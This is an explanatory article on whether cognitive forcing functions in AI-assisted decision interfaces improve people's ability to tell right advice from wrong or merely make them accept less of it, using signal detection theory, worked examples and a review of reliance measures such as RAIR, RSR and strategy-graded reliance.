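# Does cognitive forcing help people tell good AI advice from bad, or only make them accept less of it?

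## What cognitive forcing is and the two ways it can reduce errors

A cognitive forcing function is a step that designers build into an interface, at the moment of decision, to make the user think analytically before accepting advice. Here the advice comes from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which makes a recommendation about a case that a person can follow or overrule. For example, a program may suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, predict for a bank clerk whether a borrower will repay, or compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph for a border officer.

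People who get advice from an AI usually do not outperform the AI alone, even though people and machines make different mistakes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites several studies in which people with AI advice did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. This is partly because people often follow a wrong suggestion when they would have decided better on their own. Adding explanations to the advice has not helped much, and some evidence suggests that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

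Buçinca and colleagues draw on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, habitual kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). Because slow thinking takes effort, people rarely examine each recommendation on its merits. Instead, they form a rule of thumb about how good the AI is in general and act on that. A forcing function is supposed to break this habit. The method comes from medicine, where Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, proposed that emergency physicians learn deliberate checks on their own reasoning. Medical checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

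### Overreliance and underreliance

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about fifty papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, defines these terms in much the same way. It attributes overreliance to people overrating the system or underrating themselves, and underreliance to the reverse. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, though there are several competing formal definitions.

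The grid works only if every piece of advice is either right or wrong and somebody knows which. As Passi and colleagues observe, most studies assume both, and neither assumption fits systems that write text well. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked people to review AI-written plans together with the drafts based on them. Three of the five tasks contained one planted error each, and the other two contained none. The study counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as overreliance and rejecting a clean one as underreliance.

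Each row of the grid needs its own percentage. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right advice that they reject. One can be low while the other is high. An interface that never displayed the AI's advice would reduce overreliance to zero, but people would also lose all the right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, notes that counting how often people and AI give the same answer doesn't show whether the person was correct or how the advice affected what they did.

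### The main forms of forcing

The most direct method is to make the person decide first. In Buçinca and colleagues' version, people looked at a photograph of a meal, chose which ingredient to swap for one lower in carbohydrates, and only then saw the AI's suggestion. They could then change their answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tried a variant that shows the advice only if it contradicts the person's first answer.

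A forced wait delays the advice for a fixed time. Buçinca and colleagues used 30 seconds, during which the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. With advice on request, the interface shows the case alone and reveals the suggestion only if the user presses a button or key. Buçinca and colleagues regarded this as a light form of forcing. Another reason they tried it was that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what a person already thinks.

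All of these differ from concurrent advice, which appears with the case, before the person has formed a judgment. Concurrent advice may cause anchoring, because people's judgments tend to shift towards the first figure or answer they see.

Other designs keep the advice visible and make the user think it through. A partial explanation gives some of the AI's reasoning and leaves the user to work out the rest. A prompt is a question about the advice. For one prompt in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the user picked a step in the AI's plan and identified what the AI might have assumed there, either by choosing from a list or by writing an answer. For another, the user said which step was the most critical and what would happen if it changed or failed. Neither prompt had a correct answer, and the user only had to respond before continuing.

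These designs are rather different from each other. Someone who answers first has their own judgment to compare with the AI's, while someone who only waits 30 seconds may not have formed one. The prompts that Ghosh and colleagues tested came after people had read the AI's plan and draft and given a first rating of how ready they were, so the output could already have anchored them. The designs mainly share an assumption. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) states it in a survey of ways to support decisions: if people have to engage with the decision, they will rely less on bad advice. The idea behind withholding the recommendation is that people will meanwhile consider the options and weigh them against each other.

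### Two explanations for the same drop in errors

Suppose that a designer adds one of these steps and people then accept less wrong advice. Why did they?

One hypothesis, and the one designers have in mind, is that forcing improves discrimination, the ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues expected that people who had to wait would form their own guess and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it, and that people who had already answered would want to know why the AI disagreed. Such checking exposes flaws only in advice that has them, so people should accept much less of the wrong advice and little or no less of the right advice. They could even accept more of the right advice, since examining it may persuade them.

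The rival hypothesis is that forcing only lowers the reliance level, meaning how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, whether or not the AI is right. Acceptance would then fall for right advice as well as wrong advice. This could happen without anyone thinking harder. People who have already committed to an answer may stick to it. People who have to press a button for advice may not bother, and so have no suggestion to follow. People may also take a pointed question about the AI's assumptions as a hint that the AI is unreliable. If people rely on a rule of thumb about the AI's general quality, as Buçinca and colleagues suppose, a forcing step might make that rule less favourable without stopping people from using it.

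Both hypotheses predict less overreliance, so a fall in overreliance cannot show which is correct. Telling them apart requires evidence of how people respond to correct advice, which is easy to leave out when describing what forcing achieves. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulation by chatbots, credits forcing with reducing automation bias (the tendency to favour an automated system over contrary information) more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. That may well be true, but it would also be true if users had merely become harder to persuade. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gives a concrete reason to consider this possibility, because forcing reduced overreliance but overall performance did not differ significantly.

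In a 2022 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote that her first reaction to results like these was disappointment, and she wondered whether interrupting people was really all it took to improve their decisions. She suggested that researchers with more elaborate designs use the effect of a simple interruption as a baseline, since it shows how much of the improvement comes from people just paying attention. To test the lower-reliance hypothesis, researchers also need a second baseline, in which people follow the AI less often but pay no more attention than before.

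A forcing step can make people check the AI's recommendations more carefully and, at the same time, make them warier of all of them. The practical question is how much of each effect a given design produces.

### A worked example

Three hypothetical interfaces each show users AI advice on 100 cases, and the advice is right in 80 and wrong in 20. Interface A shows the advice immediately, with no forcing. Its users accept 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. They therefore accept 72 of the 80 right recommendations and reject 8 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 80 correct decisions, the same number they would have made by accepting everything.

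Interfaces B and C each add a forcing step. With either one, people accept 35% of the wrong advice, down from 60%. They also accept less of the right advice, but the drop is larger with B (to 74%) than with C (to 88%).

| Interface | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Wrong advice rejected | Handled correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
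| A | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| B | 59.2 | 20.8 | 7 | 13 | about 72 |
| C | 70.4 | 9.6 | 7 | 13 | about 83 |

B and C both reduce overreliance by 25 percentage points, which avoids five errors in every 100 cases, so a researcher who looked only at the wrong advice would report the same success for both. But B's users also reject nearly 13 pieces of right advice that A's users would have accepted, and end up well behind A's users overall, while C's users reject fewer than two and end up ahead.

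Signal detection theory measures discrimination (d′) separately from the acceptance threshold (c). The 74% for Interface B is the figure it gives for people who tell right advice from wrong as well as A's users do but are less willing to accept any of it. Ignoring advice at random would leave even fewer pieces handled correctly. If A's users discarded a fixed share of the advice they would otherwise have accepted, regardless of its quality, and this lowered their acceptance of wrong advice to 35%, their acceptance of right advice would fall to 52.5%. They would handle only 55 pieces correctly.

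Small losses on right advice matter so much here because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. The 25-point fall in overreliance saves five cases, but a fall of just 6.25 points in the acceptance of right advice would cancel that gain. The more accurate the AI, the smaller the fall needed to cancel the same reduction in overreliance. In the face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues, the AI was right 92.5% of the time, so right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones by more than twelve to one.

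Interface B becomes better than Interface A when the AI is poor. If the AI were right in only 50 of the 100 cases, and people accepted the same percentages as before, A's users would handle 65 pieces of advice correctly, B's about 70 and C's about 77. When the AI is wrong often enough, being more reluctant to accept its advice reduces errors, even though B's users are no better at spotting its mistakes.

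Handling advice correctly also doesn't always lead to a correct decision. When there are only two possible answers, as when an officer must say whether two faces match, rejecting a wrong recommendation leaves the right one. In the meal task, people chose from about ten ingredients, so they could reject the AI's mistake and still make one of their own. When a task has several possible answers and only one is right, the counts in the table set an upper limit on joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with AI advice.

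## Discrimination and willingness to accept: how to separate them

In the worked example, interfaces B and C reduced acceptance of wrong advice by the same amount and differed only in how often people accepted right advice. Signal detection theory converts the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice into separate measures of discrimination and willingness to accept. Psychologists developed the theory for judgments based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded or whether a person has seen a face before.

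The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the problem with a memory test. Someone studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and calls each one familiar. That is a perfect score, but a person with no memory could get it by always saying yes. Adding 25 new faces to the test exposes the difference, because the person with no memory says yes to those too. A study that reports only overreliance has the reverse flaw, since a person who rejected all AI advice would get a perfect score.

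Applied to advice, the theory assumes that each recommendation gives the user an impression of how good it is. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but some wrong advice looks better than some right advice. The user accepts whatever looks good enough. How often they accept each kind depends on discrimination, which is how far apart the two sets of impressions are, and on the acceptance threshold, which is how good an impression they require. No single threshold is correct, and instructions or incentives can change the one a user applies.

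The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that people accept, so underreliance is 1 − H. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that they accept, which is overreliance.

### Calculating d′ and c

The theory assumes that impressions of each kind of advice follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For any percentage, z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the point below which that percentage of the curve lies. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets can calculate z directly. The same change in percentage changes z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.13 to z, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.36.

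The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

d′ is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. It is 0 when people accept both at the same rate. The other measure, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means a general tendency to accept and a positive c a general tendency to reject, which is also how Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it for AI advice. Readers who compare studies should check the sign, because some sources leave out the minus. The encyclopedia does so in its formula for c, and this reverses the meaning of the numbers in its tables.

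For Interface A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25. Their difference gives a d′ of 1.03, and the negative of their average gives a c of −0.77.

| Interface | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.39 | 1.03 | −0.13 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.17 | −0.39 | 1.56 | −0.39 |

B's users are no better than A's at telling right advice from wrong, but their threshold for accepting advice is about two thirds of a standard deviation higher. C's users also have a higher threshold than A's, but they discriminate better, which is why they reject so little right advice.

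### The curve through A and B

The relationship is easier to see on a chart with the share of wrong advice accepted along the bottom and the share of right advice accepted up the side. Someone who rejects everything is in the bottom left corner, and someone who accepts everything is in the top right. People who can't tell right advice from wrong fall somewhere on the diagonal between those corners.

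Moving the threshold shifts people with a d′ of 1.03 along a curve that bows above the diagonal, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. When they accept 10% of wrong advice, they accept 40% of right advice, and at 20% they accept 57%. The curve passes through B at 35% of wrong advice and 74% of right advice, and through A at 60% and 90%. C lies directly above B, on a higher curve. If C's users relaxed their threshold until they accepted 60% of wrong advice, as A's users do, they would accept about 97% of right advice.

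On a simpler measure, H − F, A scores 30 percentage points and B scores 39, so B would appear to have improved discrimination. According to the encyclopedia, all such measures depend on theoretical assumptions. Using H − F usually implies that people either detect an item's quality or don't, whereas d′ assumes that their impressions vary continuously. The finding that B only moves the threshold therefore depends on the continuous model. That model is plausible for advice, since people can usually say that one recommendation seems a little more convincing than another.

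The best place for the threshold depends on how often the AI is right. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for someone deciding whether a signal is present. With right advice as the signal, and both kinds of mistake equally costly, it becomes:

β* = (1 − p) / p

Here p is the share of advice that is right. The user should accept a recommendation if the impression it makes is at least β* times as likely to come from right advice as from wrong advice. In the worked example p is 0.8, so β* is 0.25. This threshold is low because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. For people with a d′ of 1.03, a β* of 0.25 corresponds to a c of about −1.35. A's users, at −0.77, are too strict, and B makes them stricter still. But if the AI were right only half the time, the best c would be 0, and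 B's users would be close to it.

Misinformation researchers have also had to ask whether an intervention improves discrimination or only moves the threshold. In the browser games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players pose as producers of fake news to learn its tricks. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less believable afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies using the area under the ROC curve, which runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. Where the true and fake headlines were comparable, the games mainly made people more sceptical of both. In one experiment the area was 0.88 before and after play, while the index of bias moved from −0.16 to 0.14, towards calling news false. Two meta-analyses disagree.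 Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discrimination with no increase in bias. Their team includes Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the first evaluation of *Bad News*. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation made people stricter without improving discrimination. The choice of test items may explain some of the conflict. One study in India had found a clear gain, but every participant saw one set of headlines before playing and a second set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, swapped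 the sets for about half of their 150 Indian participants and found no significant gain in discrimination.

Studies of cognitive forcing should therefore use equally hard cases in every condition. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham caution that c, the measure of bias, can rise either because people demand stronger evidence or because all the items look worse to them while their standard stays the same. So a prompt about the AI's assumptions could make users stricter or make every recommendation seem more doubtful, and researchers couldn't tell from c which had happened.

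### Comparing forcing with ignoring advice at random

Neither d′ nor c accounts for how well people would do without the AI. A test that does must compare final answers and include a group that decides the same cases unaided. Each group is a point on a new chart, with accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong on the horizontal axis and accuracy on cases where the AI is right on the vertical axis.

Suppose that people using Interface A start to ignore the advice on a share q of cases, without regard to its quality, and decide those cases as they would have done alone. On cases where the AI is right, their accuracy becomes:

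(1 − q) × assisted accuracy + q × unaided accuracy

The same formula holds for cases where the AI is wrong. As q rises from 0 to 1, the group moves along a straight line from its assisted point to its unaided point. A forcing function that does more than make people ignore the AI has to move the group above that line.

If the task has only two possible answers, A's users get 40% of cases right when the AI is wrong and 90% when it is right. B's users get 65% and 74%, and C's users get 65% and 88%. Suppose that people without the AI would get 75% of both kinds of case right. To reach 65% when the AI is wrong, A's users would have to ignore the advice at random about 71% of the time, and they would then get 79% right when the AI is right. B's users get only 74% right when the AI is right, so B is below the line, and its users would have done better to ignore most of the advice at random and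 answer on their own.

B would look better if people were less accurate on their own. Suppose they would get only 65% of cases right without the AI, both where the AI is right and where it is wrong. A's users could then match B's 65% on cases where the AI is wrong only by ignoring it completely, which would also lower their accuracy to 65% on cases where it is right.

| Unaided accuracy | Random ignoring, AI right | Interface B, AI right | Interface C, AI right |
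|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 79% | 74% | 88% |
| 65% | 65% | 74% | 88% |

Every group in the table is 65% accurate when the AI is wrong. C is above the line in both rows. B is below it in one row and above it in the other, although B's d′ equals A's in both.

The two tests can disagree like this because a higher threshold and random ignoring discard different recommendations. B's users drop the advice that looks weakest to them, which is more often wrong, whereas people who ignore advice at random drop good and bad advice alike. But people who ignore a correct recommendation may still reach the same answer themselves. The 52.5% figure for random ignoring in the original worked example left this out by counting every discarded recommendation as a rejection, which is the worst case for ignoring advice. The better people are on their own, the fewer correct answers they lose by ignoring the AI,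 and the higher the baseline a forcing function must beat.

A rise in d′ can be misleading for the same reason. If A's users ignored a random 71% of the advice and answered on their own with 75% accuracy, their d′ would rise from 1.03 to 1.20, although nobody had examined the advice more carefully. People who never saw the advice would agree with 75% of the right recommendations and 25% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.35. In both cases, the higher d′ comes from people's own knowledge of the task.

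A group can also land above the line without having checked the advice better. A forced wait gives people more time with the case, which may improve their own answers, so the unaided group should get the same time. The group average could also land above the line if the people who ignore the AI most are those who do best without it. Still, the evidence for improved discrimination is much stronger when a forcing function both raises d′ and lands above the line, as C does, than when it passes only one of these tests.

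### Detecting the AI's errors and doing the task

These measures also matter outside the laboratory, because laws and ethical guidelines call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for analysing such oversight with signal detection theory. They consider oversight effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system, whether these come from inaccurate or unfair outputs. To achieve this, they argue, overseers must reliably detect errors and then intervene effectively.

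An overseer who blocks every output and one who approves every output differ only in their threshold for intervening, since neither is telling good outputs from bad. This is a reason to measure detection separately from readiness to intervene.

Since oversight aims to find errors, it makes sense to treat a wrong output as the signal. A hit is then rejecting wrong advice, and a false alarm is rejecting right advice. Compared with treating right advice as the signal, this leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. Unfair outputs are harder because someone must first decide which ones are unfair, and d′ is only as trustworthy as that decision. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* already applies signal detection theory to accuracy, in two online experiments on how the presentation of information affects people's ability to check what an AI has extracted.

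Other studies calculate a different d′, for the task itself. If the signal for a border officer is that two faces match, a hit is saying "match" when they do, whatever the AI advised. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measures sensitivity this way, as the ability to tell whether a set of words contains a given theme.

A person can score high on one kind of sensitivity and zero on the other. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of matching pairs and 90% of non-matching pairs, and an officer copies every answer. The officer's d′ for the task is z(0.90) − z(0.10), or 2.56, which is excellent. But the officer accepts all the advice, right or wrong, and so shows no discrimination between the two. Reporting only task sensitivity would credit the officer with the AI's ability.

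The two versions of c also measure different things. The task version measures how readily someone says "match". An officer who became warier of the AI might reject more of both its "match" and its "no match" answers, which might leave the task version of c unchanged.

Douer and Meyer describe an older model of the task that does take account of the advice. They treat the person and an alarm system as two detectors of the same event, each with its own information. A person who has a reliable alarm should need less evidence to declare a problem when the alarm sounds, and more when it is silent. The person therefore has two cutoffs, and the distance between them shows how strongly the person follows the alarm. To find out whether people follow it at the right times, researchers still have to compare how they respond when it is correct with how they respond when it is wrong.

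### Where the formulas can go wrong

Calculating d′ from a single pair of acceptance rates assumes that impressions of right advice vary as much as impressions of wrong advice. If they don't, d′ changes even when people move only their threshold for accepting advice, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out. For example, if impressions of right advice were a quarter more spread out than impressions of wrong advice, and A's users raised their threshold until they accepted 35% of wrong advice, they would accept 78% of right advice. Their d′ would rise from 1.03 to 1.16 with no change in ability. If the spread were a fifth smaller instead, d′ would fall to about 0.87. A small change in d′ alongside a large change in c is therefore weak evidence that ability has changed.

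If users rate their confidence in each recommendation, researchers can try every possible cutoff on the scale, trace the whole ROC curve and measure the area under it without assuming that the ratings for good and bad advice are equally spread. An experiment that records only acceptance or rejection gives one point, and many different curves could pass through it.

The theory also assumes that each person's threshold stays constant. *Signal detection with criterion noise* (Benjamin, Diaz and Wee, 2009) challenges this assumption in research on memory. Differences in strictness between people cause a similar problem when researchers calculate d′ from group averages. For example, two users might each have a d′ of 1.03, but one accepts 96% of right advice and 75% of wrong advice, while the other accepts 40% and 10%. Their average rates are about 68% and 43%, which give a d′ of only about 0.65.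 If a forcing function made some people much stricter and left others unchanged, the group's d′ could fall even though nobody had become worse at discriminating. Where possible, researchers should calculate d′ for each person and then average the results.

d′ is hard to calculate when there are few cases, because z has no finite value at a rate of 0 or 1, and people who see only a handful of wrong recommendations often accept all or none of them. A common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/N and a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of cases of that kind. With 25 cases of each kind, someone who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 4.1. With two clean tasks and three flawed ones, as in Ghosh and colleagues' study, the same perfect performance would give only 1.64. Values of d′ from experiments of different lengths are therefore hard to compare. According to the encyclopedia,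 frequent rates of 0 or 1 are a fault in the experiment, and researchers should change the procedure rather than switch to a measure that hides the problem.

In tasks with many possible answers, such as the meal task, people can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer. These mistakes don't affect d′. If C's users found the right answer in only half of the cases where they rejected wrong advice, their accuracy when the AI is wrong would be 32.5% instead of 65%, but their d′ would stay the same. The comparison with random ignoring does count these mistakes, because it uses final answers.

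People can agree with an AI without relying on its advice. A doctor might have made the same diagnosis anyway, but a study that only compares final answers would count this as acceptance. Berger and colleagues avoid this by asking for the person's own answer first and counting only the cases where it differs from the AI's. But answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so if people who receive concurrent advice also had to do it, they would be using the same interface as the group they are meant to be compared with. For them, researchers have to estimate from a separate unaided group how often people would have agreed with the AI anyway.

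## Definitions of appropriate reliance and what each can detect

Signal detection theory can separate better discrimination from lower reliance, but researchers who study AI advice rarely use it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis review 22 experiments and list neither d′, which measures discrimination, nor c, which measures response bias. Sixteen of the experiments reported accuracy, thirteen reported overreliance, and only eight reported underreliance.

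To compare the measures that researchers do use, suppose that a radiologist decides whether each scan shows a tumour, then sees the AI's answer and can change her own. They disagree about 20 scans. The AI is right about 12 of these, and she switches to its answer on 9 of them. She is right about the other 8, but switches on 4 of them. The hospital then adds a prompt asking her what the AI might have missed. On another 20 disagreements with the same split, she switches on 6 of the 12 scans where the AI is right and on 2 of the 8 where she is right.

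| Measure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Right advice accepted | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Disagreements in which she follows the AI (reliance level) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Disagreements in which her final answer is correct | 13 of 20 (65%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Her d′ for these disagreements is 0.67 both times. The prompt made her harder to persuade but no better at telling when the AI is right.

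### Overreliance alone and combined scores

Reporting only overreliance would make it look as if the prompt had halved her errors, even though she now gets one more scan wrong overall than before.

Overreliance rates are also hard to compare between studies because researchers calculate them differently. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the number of times a person accepts wrong advice by the number of all disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. By that formula, the radiologist's overreliance is 10% instead of 20%, although her behaviour is the same as in the table.

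The reliance level, which some studies report as the "switch fraction", can show that a person follows the AI less often, but not whether doing so is appropriate.

Five of the 22 experiments used a combined score, the share of disagreements in which the final answer is correct. In the example, this score falls from 65% to 60%, which does show the harm. But the result depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI had been right on 8 of the 20 scans instead of 12, and the radiologist had accepted the same percentages of right and wrong advice, her score would have risen from 60% to 65%. The prompt would have seemed to improve her judgment, when it had only made her more reluctant to follow an AI that was usually wrong.

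The same thing can happen when people follow the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against treating the higher score as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

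### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures, one for good advice and one for bad. Both use only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the person changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

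Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

The radiologist's RAIR falls from 75% to 50% and her RSR rises from 50% to 75%. The prompt made her accept less advice without making her better at telling good advice from bad, since she lost as much on right advice as she gained on wrong advice. A prompt that improved her discrimination might have raised RSR to 75% and left RAIR at 75%.

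If someone switches to the AI's answer at random, their RAIR and RSR add up to 100%, however often they switch. Switching 30% of the time, for example, gives an RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. The radiologist's add up to 125% with or without the prompt, so she has some ability to tell when the AI is right, and the prompt has not changed it. The sum equals H − F plus 100%, so it has the same weakness as H − F and can change when only the threshold moves. Researchers who have both numbers can calculate d′ instead, using RAIR as the hit rate and 1 − RSR as the false alarm rate.

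This reference point changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the AI's answer, while the other also saw highlights on the words in the review that had most influenced it.

| Group | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
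|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% |

People in the first group switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, so they would have done about as well by switching at random. This is unsurprising, because people are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews. Schemmer and colleagues took the group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it was high because people mostly kept their own answers.

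The highlighted words raised RAIR by about nine points, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people were not simply following the AI more, because that would have lowered RSR significantly. But the t-statistic they report implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in RSR from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so their data can't rule out that RSR fell by as much as RAIR rose.

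The trade-off was clearer in another experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). People who saw explanations with examples had a RAIR between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than people who saw explanations based only on features of the case, but an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than people who saw no explanation. If the experiment had measured only RAIR, examples would have looked like an improvement.

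Schemmer and colleagues use the pair to describe degrees of appropriateness. They reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a stricter, yes-or-no condition, in which the person and the AI together must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. To outperform the AI, the person must correct more errors by rejecting wrong advice than she introduces by rejecting right advice. Without the prompt, the radiologist corrects four errors and introduces three. With it, she corrects six and introduces six, so she does no better on these scans than the AI would alone. This definition would also detect the prompt's harm, but only because she did slightly better than the AI without the prompt. If she had done much better or already done worse, a similar loss would not have changed whether she met the condition.

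### The need for a first answer

RAIR and RSR use the person's first answer to distinguish following the AI's advice from having already reached the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the distinction matters ethically as well as statistically, because it makes a difference whether the AI led a radiologist into a mistake or she would have made it without the AI.

But answering first is itself a form of forcing. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce overreliance and may anchor people to their own answers, and they suggest that this could explain the low RAIR in their experiment.

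Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked participants, in at least part of the study, to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Much of what researchers know about appropriate reliance therefore comes from people who were already using a mild forcing function. When everyone in an experiment answers first, researchers can measure what a prompt or a wait adds, but not the effect of answering first, because no group skipped that step.

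Some methods reduce the problem, but none removes it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on the answers of people who worked without AI and using it to predict each person's first answer. Researchers can also have people answer all the cases alone, then show them the same cases again with advice. This puts time between the first answer and the final decision, but people may remember what they said.

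### Judging reliance by its result or by what was reasonable beforehand

All the measures so far score a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and argue that it can give absurd results. For example, two people submit identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded definition, a loan clerk should have followed the AI's advice in the first case and rejected it in the second, although the clerk had no way to tell them apart.

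Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance. A person relies appropriately if she accepts advice when she should expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it when she should expect to do better herself. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and an unsure person is right 60% of the time, it's reasonable for her to follow the AI, even on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

What a person should expect depends on what she knows. If she knows only the AI's past accuracy, her best policy is to follow either the AI or her own judgment every time. If she also knows which kinds of cases give the AI trouble, she can override it in those. Fok and Weld point out that experienced photographers usually let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow. If she knows that the AI almost never raises a false alarm, she can accept its alarms and check only the cases it clears.

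The distinction matters for cognitive forcing because some overreliance is not a mistake in the strategy-graded sense. In the loan example, a clerk can avoid accepting the bad recommendation only by also rejecting the good one that looks identical. A forcing function can reduce this kind of overreliance only by reducing reliance on good advice as well.

Outcome-graded reliance also does not measure how good people are at the task. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always recognize when the AI is right and accept its answer, and otherwise decide for themselves, so both have perfect outcome-graded reliance. But Avery is right 80% of the time on her own and Blake only 50%, so Avery sorts 82% of the images correctly and Blake 55%.

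Strategy-graded reliance would expose an interface that only makes people follow the AI less if researchers could estimate how likely the person and the AI were to be right in each kind of case. They could then count how often the interface made people reject advice they had good reason to accept. Fok and Weld leave open how to calculate this.

### Guo and colleagues' decomposition

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats the person's own answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and measures how well the person chooses between them.

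Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases of a task with two possible answers, so one of them is right each time. The AI is right with probability 0.8 in 60 of the cases and with probability 0.3 in the other 40.

The reliance level is, as before, the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI.

The rational baseline is the best score available to someone who must follow the same source every time. Always following the AI would give 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3 = 60 correct answers on average, and people who always kept their own answers would get 40, so the baseline is 60.

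The rational benchmark is the best score available to someone who can recognise each kind of case and knows the probabilities. She would follow the AI in the 60 cases where it is strong and use her own judgment in the other 40, for a score of 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.7 = 76. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 60%. Guo and colleagues call reliance above this level over-reliance and reliance below it under-reliance, so the terms describe a person's general tendency to follow the AI, not whether they accept wrong advice or reject right advice.

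The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is 16 correct answers, the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues measure losses relative to this gap.

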